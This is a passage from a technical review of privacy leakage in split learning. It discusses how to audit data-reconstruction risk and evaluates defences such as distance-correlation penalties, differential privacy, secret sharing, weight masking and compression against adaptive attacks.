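where det F is the determinant of F and E averages over records. A higher score means more leakage. The formula needs a value for σ even if the client adds no noise, and doubling σ lowers every score by 0.69. FSInfo can therefore rank networks that use the same σ, but its absolute value means little.

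The paper reports a correlation of 0.99 between FSInfo and the error of a trained decoder on both VGG-5 and ResNet-18, but each figure comes from only four split points. Many measures that fall with depth would correlate well with the error, because leakage generally falls with depth too. On ResNet-18, the attack sometimes did worse than the score suggested, which the paper attributes to a weak attacker. The score could equally be wrong, because nobody knows the true amount of leakage.

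The paper also gives a "worst-case" limit, meaning the worst case for the attacker. It shows that every attack must do badly on at least one record, but it guarantees nothing for the person whose record is easiest to reconstruct.

One study found that leakage was high in untrained networks, fell during training, and rose again as the networks began to memorise their data. The server sees the smashed data at all these stages, so an audit of only the finished network could miss the stages when leakage is highest.

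### What an audit should report

Unlike the server, a client has both its private records and its own layers, so it can train a decoder on some of its records paired with their smashed data and score it on the rest. If this decoder does much better than a surrogate attack, the client's safety depends on keeping its weights secret. An audit should report both results and repeat the tests at several points in training. It should also include a search-based attack, because Hwang and colleagues found that searches did better when the smashed data was large and decoders did better when it was small.

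The surrogate attack should use two kinds of public data: a held-out share of the client's own collection, which gives a cautious estimate of the risk, and images that an outsider could obtain, which give a realistic one. The report should also state the network, the split point, the number of training steps and the colour scale, because scores cannot be compared without them.

Shabbir and colleagues treat data reconstruction, label inference and property inference as separate kinds of attack. A low score on one is little evidence of a low score on the others, and each needs its own baseline.

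| Risk | What to report | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Share of records below a stated error, and the errors of the most exposed 1% | A flat image and the class average |
| Identification | How often a recognition system picks the right person from a gallery | Chance, which is 1 divided by the size of the gallery |
| Private attributes | Accuracy for each attribute | Always guessing the most common value |
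| Labels, in the U-shaped form | Accuracy on private records | A classifier trained on the public data alone |

If the client adds noise, the audit can also give a Fisher-information limit, along with the method used to estimate P and the number of times the server sees each record.

The number of records tested matters most when failures are rare. If an attack identifies none of 300 randomly chosen patients, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 500 people in a collection of 50,000.

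## Which defences survive an attacker who adapts?

Clients can make reconstruction harder by altering the smashed data they send to the server. Researchers often test such a defence by running an existing attack against it unchanged, which can make the defence look better than it is. For example, when clients added noise to a language model's hidden states, a decoder trained on noisy states recovered far more text than one trained on clean states. A fair test should therefore assume that the server knows the defence and trains its surrogate with the defence applied.

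The server will usually know which defence the client uses, because the two parties have to agree on how they train, and in some designs the server sends the client the defence's settings. *The Art of Mixology* (2026), which proposes a defence for language models, assumes that the server may know the mechanism and adapt to it but cannot see the client's random numbers. Against such a server, a defence has to remove information from the smashed data or depend on randomness that the server cannot guess, while keeping the network accurate.

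### Distance-correlation penalties

One widely tested defence uses distance correlation as a training penalty. In a batch of images, let aⱼₖ be the distance between images j and k, and bⱼₖ the distance between their smashed data. Subtract from each distance the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the overall average, and call the results Aⱼₖ and Bⱼₖ. The distance correlation, dCor, satisfies

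dCor² = Σ AⱼₖBⱼₖ / √(Σ Aⱼₖ² · Σ Bⱼₖ²),

and the client trains the network to lower

(1 − α)·ℓ(g(f(X)), Y) + α·dCor(f(X), X),

where α sets the weight of the penalty. The client can compute the penalty alone, since it depends only on X and f(X).

Zhu and colleagues adapted SDAR by adding the same kind of penalty to the surrogate's loss, using the auxiliary images and their codes. The table shows the results on CIFAR-100, with ResNet-20 cut after the seventh block. An image filled with the average colour has an error of 0.0712 on this dataset.

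| Penalty weight α | SDAR's error | Reduction from the flat image's error | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0220 | 69% | 96.32% |
| 0.1 | 0.0257 | 64% | 96.31% |
| 0.2 | 0.0314 | 56% | 94.83% |
| 0.4 | 0.0414 | 42% | 94.31% |
| 0.8 | 0.0433 | 39% | 74.57% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is not a viable defence, because at α = 0.8 SDAR's reconstructed images are still recognisable and the network is much less accurate. But 0.8 is the worst setting to judge it by. At 0.4, the penalty nearly doubles the attacker's error and lowers accuracy by two points. SDAR's error is then about the same as PCAT's with no defence (0.0430). Doubling the weight to 0.8 lowers accuracy by another 20 points and barely affects the attack.

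These accuracies are for the images the network trained on, and the penalty may have reduced accuracy on new images by a larger or smaller amount. Even with the penalty, the reconstruction error is 42% below the flat image's, so the attacker still recovers a good deal of each picture.

The tests of FORA measured accuracy on new images, with the cut after the second layer.

| Penalty weight α | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10, SSIM of reconstructions | CelebA accuracy | CelebA, SSIM of reconstructions |
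|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.25% | 0.830 | 91.91% | 0.476 |
| 0.2 | 70.91% | 0.692 | 91.96% | 0.407 |
| 0.5 | 70.06% | 0.628 | 92.24% | 0.355 |
| 0.8 | 69.72% | 0.563 | 91.93% | 0.266 |

On faces, the strongest penalty pushed the reconstructions' scores below 0.3, the threshold for a recognisable image, without reducing accuracy. But the task was recognising smiles, which is easy and may need little of the information the penalty removes. On CIFAR-10, the squared error rose nearly fivefold, mostly because the colours were wrong, while the shapes remained visible. FORA's surrogate had no such penalty in these tests, so a version adapted to include one might recover more.

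A malicious server can defeat the penalty more directly by enlarging the gradient that competes with it. In a test of the hijacking attack on MNIST, the penalty stopped the attack only when the client weighted it so heavily that the network could not have learned an honest task either. The server then multiplied its own loss by 25, which has the same effect on the balance as dividing the client's weight by 25, and the attack worked again. The client could clip large gradients, but that would also weaken an honest server's gradients. The server can also choose a target code that has a low distance correlation with the images but is still easy to decode.

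### Dropout, weight penalties and deeper cuts

Dropout sets a random share of a network's activations to zero at each training step, which discourages memorisation. Zhu and colleagues applied it to the surrogate as well as the client. On CIFAR-100, a dropout rate of 0.4 raised SDAR's reconstruction error from 0.0220 to 0.0237 and lowered training accuracy from 96% to 86%. At a rate of 0.8, the error was 0.0250 and the accuracy 40%. Some of the fall in accuracy is expected, since a network that memorises less scores lower on its own training images, but the attack's error rose little at any dropout rate tested.

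Penalties on large weights had no measurable effect on SDAR. Across six settings on CIFAR-10, its error stayed between 0.0208 and 0.0231, compared with 0.0212 without a penalty, and the differences were within the variation between runs. Such penalties work against attacks that exploit memorised training data, but a surrogate attack exploits the encoding itself, which a well-regularised network needs as much as an overfitted one.

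Moving the cut deeper removes information, as SDAR's rising error from the fourth block to the seventh showed. Zhu and colleagues continued to the ninth block, where the client runs every convolutional layer and the server holds only 650 of the network's 274,042 weights. SDAR's error was still falling when the experiment ended, and they conclude that changing the architecture is not a viable defence. The falling error shows that a longer attack would do better, but it doesn't show that the reconstructed pictures were already good. The stronger objection to cutting this deep is the client's computing load, because a client that can run all but 650 weights has little reason to split the network.

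### Noise on the gradients protects the wrong thing

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an observer sees. A random procedure M satisfies it with a privacy budget ε and a small allowance δ if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The usual way to train a network with differential privacy is to cap the length of each example's gradient and add random noise before updating the weights. Someone who later sees the weights can then learn little about whether a particular patient was in the training set.

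In split learning, the server receives f(x) for every patient, so it does not need to learn anything from the client's weights. Suppose the client's network multiplies brightness x by a weight that would have been 2, but noise changes the weight to 2.1. The client then sends 2.1x, and a surrogate that has learned to imitate the client decodes this as easily as 2x.

*Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning* (Gawron and Stubbings, 2022) tested this protection against the hijacking attack on MNIST. The client clipped the gradients returned by the server's discriminator and added noise to them. With ε = 10, the reconstructions were far worse than without noise after 10,000 iterations (about ten passes through the data), but very accurate after 100,000. With ε = 0.5, the error was still much higher at 100,000 iterations, although it was falling steadily.

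They conclude that the noise can at most delay the attack, and their abstract reports low errors at arbitrary levels of ε. The results at ε = 0.5 do not fully support these claims. The delay might protect a client that stops after 20 passes, but that protection would depend on a stopping rule that the privacy guarantee does not include.

On CIFAR-10, the tests of FORA compared adding noise to the client's gradients with adding it directly to the smashed data. The noise scale σ is in the units of the smashed data.

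| Defence | Test accuracy | SSIM of FORA's reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.25% | 0.830 |
| Gradient noise, ε = 100 | 63.05% | 0.711 |
| Gradient noise, ε = 10 | 61.93% | 0.621 |
| Gradient noise, ε = 1 | 61.17% | 0.582 |
| Smashed-data noise, σ = 1 | 74.39% | 0.640 |
| Smashed-data noise, σ = 2 | 73.14% | 0.583 |
| Smashed-data noise, σ = 5 | 70.62% | 0.394 |

Smashed-data noise with σ = 2 gave the same protection as gradient noise with ε = 1, without the ten-point loss of accuracy. Mild noise improved the classifier, probably by reducing overfitting. On faces, smashed-data noise with σ = 2 cut the structural similarity from 0.476 to 0.140 while accuracy stayed at about 92%.

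These are the best figures for any low-overhead defence here, but they come from a test against an attacker that did not adapt. The published description of the test does not mention the attacker adding noise to the surrogate's codes or training the decoder on noisy ones. If f hardly changes, the server could also average out some of the noise over repeated passes.

### Can smashed data be differentially private?

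Adding noise to the smashed data can also give a formal guarantee if differential privacy is defined over single records instead of datasets. The client's noisy output M(x) must then be almost as likely for any other input x′. Zhu and colleagues argue that this makes the network useless, because f would have to send nearly the same thing for every image, and that differential privacy therefore cannot apply to split learning.

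The claim is right for small budgets and too strong for large ones. If M(x) satisfies the definition with δ = 0, the server must give any particular answer almost as often for the wrong class as for the right one. With K equally common classes, its accuracy on a single message cannot exceed

e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1).

| Classes | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.3% |
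| 10 | 10.9% | 23.2% | 94.3% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 2.7% | 60.0% |

A privacy budget of 5 is weak by the usual standards, but it still limits one message to 5/ln 2, or about 7.2, bits of information about the image. A CIFAR-10 label takes 3.3 bits and a recognisable photograph takes far more, so a network could in principle classify well without revealing a recognisable image.

In practice, Zhu and colleagues are closer to being right than the table suggests. The client could reach these limits only by sending little more than a randomised guess at the label, so it would have to do the classification itself. Early layers produce thousands of numbers that all vary with the image, and hiding that variation takes much more noise. The privacy budget also adds up over training, so 100 passes at ε = 5 could use a total of 500.

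Papers that report small budgets and good accuracy must therefore be using a weaker guarantee. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 0.1 for the smashed data and reached 38.9% accuracy, against 51.4% without noise. The strict definition would limit accuracy to 1.1%. Either the clients left the noise out at test time, or the budget covers something narrower than a swap of one image for any other. The second explanation is plausible, because the noise follows PixelDP, a method designed to protect classifiers against small changes to an image. In their experiments, the noise blocked a reconstruction attack at ε = 0.1 but gave little protection at larger budgets, up to 5.

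### Computing on data the server cannot read

Cryptography denies the attacker a readable sample of f(X), which every surrogate attack needs. With homomorphic encryption, the client encrypts its smashed data and the server computes on them without decrypting. The schemes support only addition and multiplication, so a network's other operations need approximations, and Zhu and colleagues consider the computation impractical for deep networks. According to *Make Split, not Hijack* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2024), earlier attempts encrypted a single fully connected layer on the server and still trained far more slowly than unencrypted models. One of these protocols also leaked information about the inputs through the gradients that the client sent back, so every message needs protection, not only the smashed data.

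Khan and colleagues use function secret sharing instead. It needs two servers that do not cooperate, and works roughly as follows.

1. The client adds a random mask to its smashed data Z and sends both servers the sum, Z + α. (Here α is the mask, not a penalty weight.)
2. Each server also holds a key, which is one half of a function that undoes the mask and applies the next operation in the network.
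3. Each server applies its key to the masked data. Either result alone looks random, but the two add up to the correct output.

The addition wraps around like a clock. If it wraps at 100, a smashed value of 7 with a mask of 58 reaches the servers as 65, and any other number from 0 to 99 would have been equally likely. An attacker who knows the method still cannot recover the value without the mask. The mask has to be new each time, because a server that received two values with the same mask could subtract one from the other to get the difference between the original values.

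On MNIST, with two convolutional layers on the client and two fully connected layers on the servers, this method was more than 96% accurate, compared with 99.3% for the same network without protection. Training took less than a seventh of the time and half the communication of running the entire network under function secret sharing. That baseline is very slow, so the comparison does not show how much slower the protected version is than ordinary split learning.

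The title promises protection from hijacking, but the threat model assumes a server that follows the protocol, which a hijacking server by definition does not. The protection probably still holds against one malicious server, since it cannot train a discriminator on codes it cannot read. That server could still corrupt its half of the gradient and spoil the training. Both servers can also see the labels. If the two servers pool their keys, they can work out the mask, recover the smashed data and run any of the earlier attacks. The client's privacy therefore depends on the two companies not colluding, rather than on how hard f is to invert.

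Function secret sharing is a form of secure multi-party computation. Zhu and colleagues knew of no work that had used secure multi-party computation to protect split learning, and they expected its overhead to defeat the purpose. Khan and colleagues show that it can work on a small network, but they do not resolve the concern about overhead for large ones.

### Random masks on the client's weights

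Wang and colleagues propose randomly masking the client's weights instead of adding noise to the data. The weights stay frozen at their starting values, and training adjusts a probability for each one. At every step, the client keeps each weight with that probability and otherwise sets it to zero, so f changes at random from one batch to the next. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 51.0%, almost the same as ordinary SplitFed and 12 points higher than the version with noise.

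The reconstruction attack in their tests failed against the masks. It adjusts made-up images until they reproduce the messages the client sent, without a surrogate or trained decoder. An adapted server could use more information. It chooses the frozen weights and sends the clients the current probabilities, so it can sample its own masks and run auxiliary images through a close copy of the client's layers. This would give it matched pairs of images and outputs, which made reconstruction easy when He and colleagues' attacker could query the network. Clients in the full system keep some of their masks private, up to half in the best-performing setting on one dataset, which would make the copy less accurate. The tests do not include such an attacker.

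The mathematical guarantees are weaker than they sound. One theorem says that masking strengthens an existing privacy budget from ε to

ln((1 − cᵈ)e^ε + cᵈ),

where d is the number of weights and c, which is below 0.5, is the lowest probability that a mask can take. With only ten weights and c = 0.4, a budget of 1 becomes 0.99993. With the thousands of weights in a real client, the change is too small to matter. The theorem also starts from a client that has already added noise, so it gives no budget at all to one that uses masks alone. A separate lower limit on the attacker's error covers a single layer and a server that guesses one mask and inverts it. The limit gets no help from any guess that happens to be right about all the weights feeding one output, which becomes more common as training pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1.

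### Decoders trained on the defended data

The paired decoder that a client can train for an audit is also a strict test of a defence, because a defence that survives it should survive a surrogate too. *DiffusedSplitFed* uses a diffusion model to disguise smashed data. It trains a separate decoder of this kind for each version of the system, but does not test an attacker that adapts over several rounds.

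### Sending fewer numbers

*LightSplit* protects the client by compressing the smashed data z that it sends. Before training, the server draws a random d × k matrix R with orthonormal columns, where d is the size of z and k is 8, 16 or 32 times smaller. The client sends Rᵀz instead of z, and the server multiplies by R to return to the original size. This loses the part of z that lies outside the span of R's columns, and knowing R does not recover it. After the fourth block of ResNet-20, the client sends 1,024 numbers per image instead of 8,192. The image itself contains three times as many numbers as the client sends.

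An optional penalty, within-class compaction, pulls the compressed codes of each class towards their average, so that they contain less information about individual images. The client computes the penalty from its own labels.

The test against SDAR adapts the attack in the most important way, because the surrogate's codes pass through the same projection as the client's. It is less clear whether the surrogate also trained with the compaction penalty. The table gives the results for U-shaped training on CIFAR-10, with the cut after the fourth block and eightfold compression. The learned compressor is a small layer trained with the network.

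| What the client sends | Squared error | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full smashed data | 0.0076 | 0.83 | 0.290 |
| Learned compression | 0.0185 | 0.68 | 0.352 |
| Projection | 0.0163 | 0.52 | 0.468 |
| Projection, compaction weight 0.01 | 0.0263 | 0.37 | 0.497 |
| Projection, compaction weight 0.1 | 0.0191 | 0.53 | 0.533 |

The learned compressor protects slightly better than the projection alone by squared error, but worse by SSIM and by LPIPS, which was computed on only 20 images. Increasing compaction tenfold improves the attacker's squared error and SSIM, which may be variation between runs. Compressing 32-fold without compaction lowered the SSIM to 0.35, still above the threshold for a recognisable picture.

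The accuracy figures come from a different network, a ResNet-18, so they cannot be paired exactly with the attack results. With eightfold compression, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 83.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.5% to 52.8% on CIFAR-100. Replacing the fixed multiplication by R with a trained layer on the server recovered about half of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-100. Compaction reduced accuracy only slightly when all clients shared the same first layers, but when each client had its own, a weight of 0.01 reduced accuracy by a third. *LightSplit* does not compare the projection with a distance-correlation penalty or with noise at equal accuracy, so it is hard to say whether the projection offers a better trade-off between protection and accuracy than either.

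FORA's perceptual distance rose from 0.467 to 0.628 under the projection but fell to 0.383 under the learned compressor, which made the leak worse. The UnSplit results are not evidence of protection, because the attack probably failed for reasons unrelated to the defence. Its results were identical to the last digit at every compression level, every compaction weight and for five further random matrices, and its reconstructions were uniformly black. On Fashion-MNIST, those black images scored only 9% worse than the attack on undefended data, which suggests that the attack was not working well there to begin with.

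*LightSplit* gives no formal guarantee. It also allows the server to learn what an average member of each class looks like, which matters most when each class is one person.

An adapted attacker could also use a generative model of images. *LightSplit* cites a proof that a signal close to what such a model can produce is recoverable from far fewer measurements than its size suggests. A server could apply the projection to its surrogate's output as well, and search a face generator G for the latent code l that minimises ‖Rᵀf̃(G(l)) − Rᵀf(x)‖². The compressed message has 1,024 numbers, twice as many as StyleGAN's usual latent code. *LightSplit*'s tests do not include this attack.
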